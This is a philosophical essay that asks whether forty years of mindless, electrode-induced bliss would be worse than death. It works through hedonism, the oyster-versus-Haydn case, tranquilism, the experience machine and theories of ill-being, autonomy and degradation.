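The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing. Bayne's *In Defence of Genethical Parity* quotes him as saying that most people think living without a limb is nowhere near bad enough to make a life worth ending, but that most also think it better not to create someone who will lack a limb. Benatar concludes that we need a stronger justification for ending a life than for not starting one.

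If Benatar is right, someone could consistently refuse to create Ann and still advise the woman to take the device. Disgust at the idea of breeding people for mindless bliss would then be poor evidence that the woman is better off dead. His standard for starting a life is so strict that any pain makes a life fail it. A life of unbroken bliss contains no pain, but Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, note that on views like his, adding even a perfect life is only neutral.

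Bayne prefers a single threshold for both starting and continuing a life, the point at which its goods just outweigh its harms. He suspects that people confuse the thought that the life of the child without a limb isn't worth starting with the thought that the parents should have had a different, healthier child. In *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?*, DeGrazia (2010) also questions how much the distinction between starting and continuing a life matters.

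In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, Leak (2026) argues that Benatar can't rely on the deprivation account. Benatar holds that even the best lives are very poor, full of hunger, itches, frustration and grief. If so, most people's remaining years have negative value, and the deprivation account implies that death would be good for them. Leak takes no position on whether life really is that bad. But a pessimist who accepts Benatar's view has a reason to like the surgeon's device, which would remove the hunger and grief.

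Benatar replies that death is also bad because it annihilates the person. This could lower the threshold below zero. If being annihilated forty years early is a loss of 40, on top of any good years missed, the device would be better than death as long as a year on it was worth more than −1. However, Benatar understands annihilation as the permanent end of a person's conscious life, including memories, values and goals. The surgeon will destroy most of those tomorrow morning. If that already counts as annihilation, the woman can't avoid it by choosing the device, and the threshold goes back to zero.

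### Where the neutral level lies

Everything now depends on what makes a year worth exactly zero, and people fix that point in different ways.

The simplest way is by how the year feels. A year is neutral if its pleasant and unpleasant feelings balance, so mindless bliss is far above zero and mindless contentment a little above it. In a later version of *Death*, Nagel writes that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive", so life can be worth living even when the bad parts outweigh the good ones. On this view, simply being conscious adds some value to the woman's year. But that value might be small, because Nagel's examples of very general goods are perception, desire, activity and thought, and she would have little of any of them.

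Other philosophers deny that anything can lift a life above zero. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) explores views on which nothing is good in itself and things are better only when they contain less of something bad. Sotala and Gloor describe a version with roots in Epicureanism and Buddhism, on which pleasure is good only because it takes our minds off discomfort and craving. Perfect bliss would then be worth zero, the same as perfect tranquillity or no further life. The woman would have no reason of her own to prefer either option, and a single headache in forty years would make death better for her. An ordinary life would be worse still, since it contains many headaches. Most people who would rather die than be wireheaded can't appeal to this view, because they think ordinary life is better than both.

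We could instead ask the person. A year is neutral if she is indifferent between living it and skipping it, and surveys about states worse than death rely on a test of this kind. The answer may depend on when we ask. Tonight the woman might prefer death, which would put bliss below zero, but in ten years her only desire will be for the pleasure to continue. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention a simple version of the test, in which one history is better for a person than another if she prefers it, but call it unsatisfactory as it stands. One problem is that people don't only want what is good for themselves. The woman might choose death to spare her children the sight of her, which wouldn't show that bliss was bad for her.

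The remaining method is to weigh all the goods and bads in a life, whether or not they are feelings. Smuts (2013), in *To Be or Never to Have Been*, calls a life worth living if it is high in objective goods and low in objective bads, and worth avoiding if the reverse is true. If pleasure is one of the goods, forty years of mindless bliss should put the woman above zero. If pleasure is worth nothing without thought or achievement, her life has no goods or bads, so she is at zero and no worse off than if she had died. This method would put her below zero only if something in her life were actually bad for her.

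There may be no exact answer to whether a state is better or worse than death. Broome expects that it is sometimes indeterminate whether prolonging a life in a way that lowers its quality would be good or bad for the person. Mindless bliss is a plausible example, since it has a huge amount of one possible good and almost none of the others.

### Unconscious survival

State (e), in which nobody feels anything, is worth zero on most of these methods, because it contains nothing good or bad to count and the value Nagel gives to being conscious doesn't apply. Only the preference test might rank (e) differently from death, because the woman could hate the idea of her body lying there. But that preference is about what happens to her body, and she could have the same one about her corpse.

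Frances Kamm's Limbo Man thought experiment, which Leak discusses, seems to show that unconscious time can have value. Limbo Man can live his life straight through, or interrupt it with a coma and wake up to enjoy the rest. His friends and circumstances wait for him, so he gets the same good experiences either way. Kamm thinks he might choose the coma just to put off the moment when everything is over. Leak replies that this is only a preference, and points to Kamm's own variation, in which the man can have slightly more good experiences if he skips the coma. The sensible choice is then to skip it, although he will die sooner.

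Even if Limbo Man is right to want the coma, his reasons don't apply to (e). The coma puts off the end of his conscious life, but the woman's would end the moment the device came on. If annihilation is an extra evil, she would suffer it at that moment, just as she would by dying.

The possibility of waking up can make a state better than death. Nagel observes that people find long-term suspended animation attractive because, from the inside, it would feel like a sudden jump to a later part of the same life. If the woman had a one in ten chance of waking from (e) to twenty ordinary years at 5, the device would be worth 10 more than death. She has no such chance, because the surgeon has promised that nobody will ever switch the device off.

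## What follows if only pleasure and suffering count

For a hedonist, unconscious survival is neither better nor worse than death, because nobody feels anything in either case. A hedonist would choose mindless bliss over death because it contains pleasure.

1. Pleasure is the only thing that makes a life better for the person living it, and suffering is the only thing that makes it worse.
2. Mindless bliss consists of intense pleasure and no suffering.
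3. Death brings neither.
4. So every year of bliss makes the woman's life better, while dying tonight adds nothing to it.

On this argument, she is far better off with the device than dead, and she may be better off than with an ordinary life. If an ordinary year is worth 5 to her and a year of bliss is worth 20, ten years of bliss equal forty ordinary ones. A hedonist considering only the woman's own welfare should therefore advise her to take the device even if she is healthy, happy and likely to live forty more years, and the device would kill her after eleven.

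Sums like these go back to Bentham, who thought that the value of a pleasure depends only on how long it lasts and how intense it is, according to Crisp's (1997) guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Crisp counts a minute of drinking blended whisky as one unit, a minute of an excellent single malt as two, and a minute of embarrassment as minus one. Three minutes of the malt are worth six units. But if you look greedy for choosing it and feel embarrassed for four minutes, your total falls to two, which is less than the three units you would have got from three minutes of the blend. The sum doesn't depend on what a pleasure is about or whether the person having it can think.

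Crisp points out that "intensity" can mean either a plain feature of a feeling, like the intensity of a colour, or something that depends on how much the person values the feeling. The case for mindless bliss is stronger on the first reading, because a mind with almost no thoughts may be unable to value one pleasure above another.

### A mollusc, an oyster and Haydn

Philosophers have tested the hedonist's conclusion for more than two thousand years by describing lives with pleasure and little else. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would like to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says that he would, and that he would need nothing more. Socrates replies that without intelligence, memory, true opinions and the power to calculate, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself, remember having done so,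 or be able to work out that he would enjoy himself tomorrow. He would be living the life "of a mollusc or some other shell-fish like the oyster" (in Harold North Fowler's 1925 translation), and Protarchus has no answer to this.

This is state (b), mindless bliss, because Socrates does not reduce the pleasures. A hedonist could reply that a baby enjoys milk without having any opinion about it, so the mollusc lacks only the knowledge that it is enjoying itself.

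Also, Socrates is asking whether pleasure is *the* good, which is a different question from ours. He takes the good to be so complete that anyone who had it would need nothing else. Pleasure fails this test because everyone would prefer a life that combined it with thought. But a life of perfect knowledge without any pleasure or pain fails it too, and few people would conclude that someone living that life would be better off dead. Protarchus calls both lives undesirable, but nobody in the passage compares either with death.

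The Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared two lives, which Kraut (2017) describes in *Oysters and Experience Machines*. One is "oyster-like", with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. The other is a human life that lasts a million years and contains as much knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure as anyone could want. McTaggart held that the oyster-like life would be better if it went on for long enough, and that eventually it would be a million times better.

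The unborn soul in the encyclopedia entry first appeared in Crisp's guidebook, where it must choose between the lives of the composer Joseph Haydn and an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The oyster's only experience is a mild pleasure like "floating very drunk in a warm bath", but the angel in charge offers to make its life as long as the soul likes.

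Suppose each of Haydn's 77 years is worth 20, so that his life is worth 77 × 20 = 1,540. If a year as an oyster is worth only 0.01, the oyster's life matches Haydn's in value after 1,540 ÷ 0.01 = 154,000 years and exceeds it from then on. After 154 billion years, it is worth a million times as much. If the pleasure is fainter, the oyster's life just takes longer to match Haydn's. At 0.0001 a year it takes 15.4 million years, and at any value above zero, however small, a long enough oyster life is worth more than his.

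Many people find this result absurd, but part of their preference for Haydn may have nothing to do with his well-being. They may be glad that his symphonies exist for the rest of us to enjoy. They may also be unable to imagine 154,000 years without boredom, but Crisp stipulates that the oyster enjoys its ten millionth bask as much as its first.

Crisp notes that the oyster is also a problem for many theories on which other things besides pleasure are good, as long as all the goods are measured on a single scale. McTaggart was not a hedonist. According to Broad's *Examination of McTaggart's philosophy*, he thought that knowledge, virtue and emotion also have value of their own, and that there is no general rule for how much pleasure is worth how much of anything else. He thought we can sometimes be certain in a particular case, and presumably he was certain that the oyster's life would eventually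 be the better one.

### Keeping Haydn ahead

A hedonist can agree with McTaggart that the oyster has the better life. Mill made the best-known attempt to avoid this conclusion while remaining a hedonist. He thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that we can find out which by asking people who know both. If they put one pleasure so far above another that they "would not resign it for any quantity" of the other, it is a higher pleasure. On this view, Crisp suggests, the pleasure Haydn took in conducting his *Oxford* symphony could be worth more than any amount of basking.

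Critics have long replied that Mill's ranking of higher pleasures over lower ones conflicts with his hedonism. If pleasure is all that matters, enough of a lower pleasure must outweigh a higher one. If the higher one is better because it is noble or intellectual, then something besides pleasure matters. Crisp thinks Mill can answer that the nature of an experience affects how pleasurable it is, and that this fact has no further explanation. But he also objects that if nobility can make an enjoyable experience more valuable, it is hard to see why it should add nothing to an experience that nobody enjoys.

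There is also a puzzle about where the higher pleasures begin. Crisp would not trade the taste of a certain café's cappuccino for any amount of scratching an itch, or trade reading philosophy for any amount of that cappuccino. So the coffee is a higher pleasure in one comparison and a lower one in the other. If we line up experiences from the most bodily to the most intellectual, at some point a small step must make an infinitely large difference. Crisp accepts this, and would choose the pleasure of reading all of Jane Austen over any amount of gentle massage. He still takes hedonism seriously, and argues in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) that philosophers dismiss it too easily.

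Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, reads Mill less strictly, as saying that people can trade the quality of a pleasure against its quantity, as they do with wine, and that no pleasure beats every amount of another. Saunders argues that Mill can still answer the oyster case. But a fixed rate of exchange would not be enough. If Haydn's pleasures were a thousand times better in quality, the oyster could match them by living a thousand times as long. The oyster's pleasure would have to trade at a worse rate the longer it lasted.

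Kraut thinks that only experiences are good for us, but that pleasure is just one part of a good experience. He considers four ways to answer the oyster argument.

One response is to deny that an oyster's pleasures add up. An oyster may want to eat now, but it has no idea of itself as existing tomorrow. On this view, it therefore has one good now and another later without ever having more good overall. A review of Kraut's book *The Quality of Life* says this implies that one endless oyster life would be no different from an endless series of oysters that each lived a few days.

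Another reply is that the oyster's pleasure stops being good for it after a certain time, even though it feels the same. In a variation, every year adds something, but less than the year before, and the total approaches a limit it never reaches. Whether this keeps the oyster below Haydn depends on how fast the value falls. Suppose the oyster's first year is worth 0.01 and each later year is worth 99.99 per cent of the one before. The total can never exceed 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 100, which is less than Haydn's 1,540. But if each year is worth 99.9999 per cent of the one before, the limit is 10,000, and the oyster overtakes Haydn after about 167,000 years. In any version of this reply, it is also hard for a hedonist to say why the ten millionth bask should be worth less than the first, since it feels as good and feeling is all that counts for a hedonist.

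Kraut prefers to say that human goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of oyster pleasure. He compares this to the way a student who writes some A papers is better than one who writes more C papers, however many more. The comparison doesn't prove much, because we judge students by the quality of their work rather than its quantity, and McTaggart would deny that we should judge lives that way. Kraut relies mainly on his own experience. He knows what a mildly pleasant taste is like, and he judges that a life of nothing else, however long, would be worse than a good human life.

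That is a fair method for judging state (c), mindless contentment, because everyone has had mild pleasures. It is much less useful for (b), because nobody has spent years in intense bliss and then compared it with reading Jane Austen. Even someone who had might not remember the bliss. Mill's test has the same weakness, since it requires judges who have enjoyed both pleasures.

### Worse than Haydn, but not worse than death

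Even if one of these replies succeeds and no amount of basking is as good as Haydn's life, the woman in the surgeon's chair has no reason to prefer death, because Haydn's life is not one of her options.

Even Mill, whose view looks the least friendly to mindless bliss, would have to say that the woman does better to take the device than to die tonight. Either way, she has had whatever higher pleasures her first forty years brought, and she will have no more of them. The only difference is that the device adds forty years of a lower pleasure. If she could also go on living as she does now, with books and friends, Mill would tell her to do that, however intense the bliss. His famous remark that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied" ranks the fool below Socrates, but it doesn't imply that the fool would be better off dead.

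Kraut's suggestions don't help the case for death either. If pleasures can't add up for a mind with no sense of its own future, forty years of bliss may be no better for the woman than an hour of it, but an hour is still better than nothing. If each further year is worth less than the last, it is still worth something. If pleasure eventually stops being good for her, the remaining years are worth zero, the same as being dead. Kraut calls the oyster's life "inferior to a human life" but does not say the oyster would be better off not living it. He also thinks being a brain in a vat that feels only bliss would be better than continuous torture.

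### If only suffering counts

Negative utilitarians think we should reduce suffering as far as we can. In the strict version, no amount of happiness makes up for any suffering, and happiness has value only when it prevents suffering. A weaker version counts happiness as good but gives suffering more weight. The weaker version leads to the same conclusion as ordinary hedonism about the woman's choice, because neither bliss nor a painless death contains any suffering. On the strict version, both options have zero value, so neither is better.

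*Tranquilism* (Gloor 2017) offers a theory of well-being that would explain why ecstasy gets a score of zero. On this theory, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for a person if and only if she has no cravings, where a craving is a conscious need for her present experience to be different. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. Pleasure is useful only because it drives out cravings, so a calm mind without them is just as well off as an ecstatic one.

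Gloor asks us to imagine lying half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning when we learn that the most intense pleasure of our lives is available nearby. To get it, we would have to walk through the cold for a minute, and after two hours of pleasure we would go back to sleep and forget everything. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed. Many people would probably stay, but the example doesn't show that the pleasure would be worth nothing, because someone can be content to miss a party they would have loved.

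A better argument for tranquilism starts from what hedonists say about bliss. Defenders of the surgeon's device often point out that the woman won't miss her friends. Gloor similarly objects to Mill that a fool isn't bothered by being a fool. But someone who is merely content isn't bothered by the lack of ecstasy either, and the dead aren't bothered by anything. If a lack matters only when the person minds it, then bliss, contentment and death are equally good. A hedonist who says that death deprives the woman of something has to accept that a lack of pleasure can count against an outcome even if nobody notices it. That position is consistent, but a hedonist who holds it can't dismiss friendship on the grounds that she won't miss her friends.

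Gloor's definition covers only experiences, but he considers it straightforward to extend it to being unconscious or dead. He reasons that if something is a problem only when someone experiences it as one, then being unconscious is not a problem, and dreamless sleep and death are as good as the best experiences. He observes that people who feel wonderfully relaxed after taking a sleeping pill rarely fight to stay awake and enjoy the feeling.

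Other writers reach the same tie by denying that positive pleasure exists. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* describes an idea, going back to Epicurus, that joy is the removal of mental pain and tranquillity is the state of having none. On this view, experiences differ only in how disturbed they are. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that people are rarely if ever completely undisturbed while awake, and that being so may be as good as an experience can get. If so, the most the surgeon could give the woman is perfect calm, and what we call ecstasy would be a brief experience of that calm. Gloor makes a weaker claim, accepting that some experiences are more pleasant than others but denying that this makes them better for a person who has no cravings left. He also admits that neuroscience can't settle the question, since a hedonist could agree with him about how pleasure works and still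 value it for its own sake.

Tranquilism ranks mindless bliss, mindless contentment, unconsciousness and death equally. It ranks compulsive stimulation below all of them because that state is full of craving. The pain patient who kept turning up her stimulator evidently needed her experience to change. A blissful woman who only wants the pleasure to continue has no such need, so her wish doesn't count against her bliss.

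### What breaks the tie

Two options that tie in theory will seldom tie in practice, because bringing them about will involve some suffering. A strict negative utilitarian should recommend death if the operation hurts and the death doesn't, but the device may be better if the woman would spend the evening before her death in terror.

The chance of failure also matters much more if bliss is worth zero than it does for a hedonist. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the device will produce craving worth −3 a year, or −120 in all, instead of bliss. The expected loss is 0.001 × 120 = 0.12. This is negligible to a hedonist who values the bliss at 20 a year, or 800 in all. But if bliss is worth zero, nothing offsets the loss, and the woman should choose death unless dying carries a risk at least as bad.

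Other people's suffering can make either the device or death the worse choice. The woman's children might grieve more if she died, or they might find it worse to visit a smiling mother who doesn't know them. Somebody also has to maintain the machines. If she could live normally instead, she might prevent more suffering in others than she would feel herself, so a negative utilitarian could advise her to refuse both the device and death.

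Her own goals may also break the tie. Gloor does not offer tranquilism as a complete moral theory, and he allows that fulfilling goals may be valuable in itself. He distinguishes goals from cravings because people can hold goals after reflection and without feeling any need at the time. He admits that tranquilism, applied alone, gives strange answers about killing happy people who want to live. A person's wish to go on living can be a strong reason not to kill them, even if their death would make no one's experience worse. The same could be true of the woman's wish not to end up in mindless bliss.

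### Pearce's alternative

David Pearce wants to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, but he does not recommend wireheading. In his essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, he looks forward to a time when historians can date the last unpleasant experience, perhaps a minor pain in some obscure sea creature. He wants genetic engineers to replace suffering with many varieties of his gradients of bliss rather than one constant pleasure. He considers electrodes and drugs "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" at best.

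His essay claims that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres never becomes boring, so he does not reject electrodes on the grounds that the pleasure would wear off. The lever-pressing experiments are weak evidence for that claim.

One of his reasons is that moods have to vary to guide what people do, as pain, fear and boredom guided our ancestors. Another is that happiness need not make people passive or selfish. He notes that drugs that act on dopamine tend to make animals explore more, and he hopes that safe relatives of MDMA could make people more loving. He also worries about persuasion, because people who hear of a world without suffering picture a rat at a lever, or the drugged citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and recoil from the whole idea.

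If suffering were the only thing that mattered, a world of varied happiness would be no better in itself than a world of uniform bliss, so Pearce needs either practical reasons or some further value to prefer varied happiness. One good practical reason is that mindlessly blissful people could not look after themselves, let alone find the last sea creatures that still suffer.

In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, a revision of the essay, Pearce (2026) puts more weight on keeping the mind intact. He describes the aim as raising the lowest level of everyday experience while preserving thought, relationships and motivation. As evidence that this is possible, he points to people who are already unusually happy and still lead active lives. One failure he warns against is a creature that likes how it feels and wants nothing, which is very close to mindless bliss. But he doesn't suggest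 that such a creature would be better off dead.

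## Whether a life of pleasure can contain anything bad

Someone who would rather die than be wireheaded probably isn't a hedonist. She may think that friendship and knowledge are good for a person in themselves, and object to mindless bliss because it lacks both. But death lacks both too, so to show that forty years of bliss would be worse than dying tonight, she has to find something in those years that is bad for the person living them, and bad enough to outweigh the pleasure.

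### What the experience machine shows

The best-known argument that pleasure is not the only thing that matters uses Nozick's experience machine, which offers any experience you like but no contact with reality. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, you would connect for the rest of your life. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody needs you to stay behind.

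A crude version of the argument says that most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, and that reality must therefore be good for us. The encyclopedia points out that this doesn't follow. Most people value wealth, but it isn't a mistake not to care about it. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation:

1. Most people would refuse to connect for life, although the machine would give them more pleasure than they have now.
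2. The best explanation for their refusal is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation for its mattering to so many people is that it really is good for them.
4. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people, and hedonism is false.

A hedonist can offer other explanations. People may refuse because they doubt the machine would work or dislike leaving the life they know. They may also refuse in order to avoid the distress they feel at the thought of connecting, which would be a hedonistic motive. Surveys designed to separate these explanations have given mixed results.

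Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, describes what the experience machine leaves out as a match between mind and world. In knowledge, a person's beliefs match the world, and in achievement, the world comes to match a person's goal. Someone on the machine who believes she has brought about world peace has neither. If Nozick's argument succeeds, this gives her a reason to prefer an ordinary life, since that is what his readers compare the machine with. He asks them not to consider whether the machine would be worse than a life of torture.

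It is consistent to refuse the machine in Nozick's example and accept it when the alternative is bad enough. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, imagines someone who is alone, in pain and achieving nothing, with no hope of escape except the machine. We can think that reality is good for this person in itself and still think they should connect, because great pleasure is worth more. Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism". People who hold it would presumably choose the machine over death as well. (Nozick did remark that plugging in is a kind of suicide, but that concerns whether the person survives, not how well they fare.)

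Hurka mentions another traditional objection, that hedonists must regard a life of nothing but mindless pleasure as ideal. Homer's lotus-eaters and the citizens of *Brave New World* are the usual examples. However, a life can be far from ideal and still be better than no life at all.

### Missing goods and positive bads

A life can lack a good, which leaves it less good than it could be, or contain a positive bad, which counts against it. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, illustrates the difference with a man who is walking to an ice cream stand when he feels excruciating pain in his back. He never gets his ice cream, which is a missing good, but he also suffers the pain, which is a positive bad. If the stand had been closed instead, he would only have missed the ice cream.

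Mathison argues that people can be better off dead only if some things are bad in themselves. Following L. W. Sumner, he requires a complete theory of well-being to allow for goods, bads and a neutral point between them. Philosophers have written far more about the goods than the bads. Shelly Kagan, in *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, argues that they were wrong to assume that a theory of what makes a life go badly would follow easily from a theory of what makes it go well.

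A numerical example shows what the critic of wireheading needs for their argument. Suppose, on a new scale, that an ordinary year is worth 10 to the woman, mostly because of her friends, her work and what she learns.

| | Pleasure | Other goods | Bads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | +3 | +8 | −1 | +10 |
| Bliss with nothing bad in it | +6 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| Bliss with some bads | +6 | 0 | −4 | +2 |
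| Bliss with bads that cancel the pleasure | +6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Bliss with worse bads | +6 | 0 | −8 | −2 |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the table's second column already accounts for the 8 points of missing goods, so subtracting them from the 6 points of pleasure would count their absence twice. Doing so would put bliss at −2, but we would have to make the same subtraction for death, which would fall to −8, so bliss would still be 6 points ahead.

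People who value many things might reply that pleasure shouldn't count for so much when a life contains nothing else. Hurka (2019) objects that if a theory simply adds up different goods, intense enough pleasures could make up for the lack of all the others. He suggests that a theory may do better if the value of each good depends on how much of the others a life has. Suppose pleasure without any other goods is worth only a tenth as much as usual. A year of bliss then drops from 6 to 0.6, which is much worse than an ordinary year but still better than death. The total would fall below zero only if the imbalance were itself bad.

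Bads might also weigh more than goods. Woodard, in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, considers whether equal quantities of good and bad contribute equally to how well a life goes. If bads count double, more than 3 units of bad would be enough to make bliss worse than death. But the weighting makes no difference if the blissful life contains nothing bad.

### False belief and ignorance

Ignorance is a poor candidate for a positive bad. Everyone is ignorant of infinitely many truths, so if each unknown truth made a life worse by the same amount, every life would be infinitely bad.

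False belief is a more plausible example of something bad that a life of pleasure can contain. According to Mathison, Kagan thinks that the worst state to be in is believing something false against the evidence, as young-Earth creationists do, and that this is bad for the believer. Hurka thinks it matters what the belief is about. On his view, Aristotle's many errors in physics and biology weren't particularly bad, partly because his beliefs may have been justified, but false beliefs about one's own surroundings are much worse. He thinks having them is more bad than having true ones is good. This may explain why the experience machine is so unappealing, since a man in it thinks he has just won the World Series when he is floating in a tank.

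Hurka discusses what makes the world better or worse rather than what is good for the man, though Mathison thinks a similar point plausibly applies to well-being. If so, years on the experience machine contain something bad, rather than just lacking something good, and a critic could try to argue that this bad outweighs the pleasure.

The woman in mindless bliss has few if any false beliefs, because she has almost no beliefs at all. So if false belief is bad enough to make the experience machine worse than death, it is also a reason to prefer mindless bliss to the machine. This is surprising, because people usually find mindless bliss more horrible.

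### Failure and unwanted outcomes

Mathison argues that if achievement is good for people, it has an opposite that is bad for them. He calls the worst form of this opposite "bungling" and compares it with believing something against the evidence. But people can only bungle what they attempt, and the woman will attempt nothing after tomorrow morning. If she is halfway through writing a novel, it will stay unfinished, as it would if she died tonight.

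Desire theorists face a similar question. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) asks what is bad for us if getting what we want is good for us. The usual answer is having a desire frustrated. On that view, the device is about as bad for the woman as death, since either would prevent her from finishing her novel and seeing her children grow up.

Mathison prefers to say that what is bad for someone is getting something she has an aversion to, which is different from failing to get something she wants. This is more promising for the critic, because many people have a strong aversion to spending decades as a mindless, smiling body. Death would spare the woman that, though she may have an aversion to death too. If her aversion to mindless bliss is stronger, a desire theorist can say that the device involves a positive bad that death does not. But she will lose that aversion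 along with most of her mind, and people disagree about whether it should still count against the years after she loses it.

### Lost autonomy

The woman will never make another decision. Mathison considers three ways to score a person's control over her own life. The scale might run from 0 for no control to +100 for full control, from −100 to 0, or from −50 to +50. A complete lack of control would be bad in itself, rather than just the absence of something good, only on the second and third scales.

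Mathison tests this with happy people who have little control over their lives. The Epsilons in *Brave New World*, the lowest caste in a society that designs people for their jobs, are generally contented. Truman, in the film *The Truman Show*, is happy in a town that is secretly the set of a television show. Mathison thinks their lives are worth living, so their lack of autonomy can't be bad enough to outweigh the good in them. It could still be mildly bad, and he admits that he can't refute that view, but he thinks a complete lack of autonomy is neutral.

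He suggests that we think it is worse than neutral because we confuse how badly off someone is with how badly someone else has treated them. It is wrong to deceive Truman, and it would be wrong to force the device on the woman, but we can't tell from either wrong how well their days go. If she lost her autonomy through an accident, Mathison would say the loss was just as bad for her, although nobody had wronged her.

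Some philosophers think that nothing else benefits a person without autonomy. Will Kymlicka, whom Mathison quotes, holds that "My life only goes better if I am leading it from the inside." On this view the woman's pleasure might be worth nothing, because she isn't leading her life. The critic would still need to find something bad in her bliss, but even a slight bad would make it worse than death, because the 6 points of pleasure would no longer count.

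The condition is hard to believe, though. A doctor who treats a patient without her consent wrongs her, but Mathison points out that the patient still benefits from getting well. It seems even less plausible that pleasure is good only for those who have autonomy, since a baby's enjoyment of milk is good for the baby.

### Degradation

Mindless bliss may be bad simply because it is a degrading way for a human being to live. One version of this idea starts from human nature. According to Mathison, Kraut claims in his earlier book *What is Good and Why* that living things do well when they develop in the way that suits their kind, and badly when something prevents or spoils that development. A woman who can't think might be doing badly, however good she feels, in the same way as a plant that can't grow.

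Mathison doubts that this theory can even explain why ordinary pain is bad. Kraut says that our sensory system isn't functioning as it should when we feel pain, but a healthy nervous system should produce pain when you put your hand on a hot stove. Mathison also argues that theories based purely on perfecting human nature leave no room for positive bads, since nobody can perfect herself by a negative amount. On such a theory, a woman who has stopped using her mind scores zero, the same as if she were dead.

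Another version says that the pleasure is the wrong kind. A torturer's enjoyment of his victim's screams is bad, and Hurka thinks it would be better if the torturer felt no pleasure. But this pleasure is bad because of what the torturer is pleased about. Hurka distinguishes pleasures that are about something, such as being pleased by a friend's promotion, from simple ones, such as the taste of a peach. The woman's bliss is simple, so she isn't enjoying anyone's suffering, or even her own degradation.

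The critic could also compare her with a man whose colleagues ridicule him behind his back, but who believes they respect him and never finds out. Many people think the ridicule makes his life worse, so apparently something can be bad for a person who doesn't notice it. Degradation could be bad in this way. But nobody thinks the man should prefer death to a happy life with secret ridicule. For degradation to make her life worse than death, it must be far worse than ridicule, and the critic needs an argument for that beyond the disgust the rest of us feel.

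### Anti-meaning

In *Anti-Meaning and Why It Matters*, Campbell and Nyholm (2015) propose that lives can be worse than meaningless. They call the opposite of meaning "anti-meaning" and sketch four theories of it to match four leading theories of meaning. Nyholm and Campbell's later *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life* discusses whether we need the idea.

The critic needs the distinction between meaningless and anti-meaningful lives, because a year must be anti-meaningful, not just meaningless, to score below zero. But mindless bliss looks meaningless rather than anti-meaningful. If a life has meaning when it makes the world better, it has anti-meaning when it makes the world worse, as a successful slave trader's life does. The woman in the chair does little of either. If meaning instead comes from devotion to worthwhile projects, anti-meaning would come from devotion to terrible ones, and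 she has no projects.

A critic might reply that the device makes a mockery of her earlier life by turning someone who cared about people and ideas into someone who cares only about an electric current. That is a kind of anti-meaning, but it depends on her past, so it wouldn't apply to someone who had been in bliss from birth.

It is also unclear how much anti-meaning matters to a person's own well-being. The slave trader's life may be worse than meaningless and still go very well for him. We might wish he had died young, but for the sake of the people he sold rather than his own.

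### Contented infants and animals

Babies and animals are the most serious problem for nearly all of these candidates. A contented baby knows very little, has achieved nothing and can't run its own life. The same is true of a contented cow for as long as it lives. If lacking knowledge, achievement and autonomy were a positive bad, babies and cows would have it too, with much less pleasure to offset it.

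Suppose that lacking knowledge, achievement and autonomy lowers the value of a life by 7 points a year. The woman's bliss would then be worth −1, slightly worse than death. If a baby's mild contentment is worth 1, the same deduction puts the baby at −6, which implies that the baby would have been better off without a happy first year. Few people believe this about babies or contented dogs.

A baby who dies suddenly after a happy year would not have been better off without that year, and contentment seems good for dogs and cows even though they will never learn much. These examples count against the objection that babies are a special case because they are learning and because their first year leads to the rest of their lives.

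### What she was and what she could have been

The usual reply is that the woman, unlike a baby or a cow, used to have a mind and could have had one for forty more years. This is why Nagel thought his injured man was unfortunate but didn't pity ordinary babies. Perhaps a lack that is harmless in a cow is a positive bad for someone who has lost, or fallen short of, something better.

The critic has to say that a fall to a less valuable life is a positive bad only if it is severe enough, perhaps when a person loses the ability to think. Suppose a brilliant physicist has a life worth 30 a year until an illness leaves her with average intelligence, and she becomes a cheerful gardener with a life worth 10 a year. If the fall counts as a positive bad of 20, her new life is worth −10 a year, and she would be better off dead. That is absurd, since her life is good by anyone's standards.

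Suppose two people have the minds of contented infants, one from birth and the other because of an accident at 40. They spend their days the same way, enjoying the same meals and warm baths. On the critic's view, the second may be better off dead while the first is not. This is consistent, because the past can matter, but it isn't obvious how the accident makes each later day worse. Losing his adult mind was a disaster for the second man, but he would also have lost it if he had died in the accident.

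The same is true of the woman, who will lose her thoughts and friendships whichever option she takes. The critic can say that only a living woman can be a diminished version of herself, just as only a living Nelson could be without his arm. But the critic still has to explain why having this lack and 6 points of pleasure is worse than having nothing.

Comparing her life with what she could have been helps even less. If her only alternative is death, the device doesn't stop her from being anything she could otherwise have been. She would have had an ordinary life if the surgeon had never appeared, but that is just as true if she dies. Possibilities can also change without making a contented life bad. If someone invented a drug that gave dogs human intelligence, every dog that didn't get it would fall short of what it could have been, but it would not be better off dead as a result.

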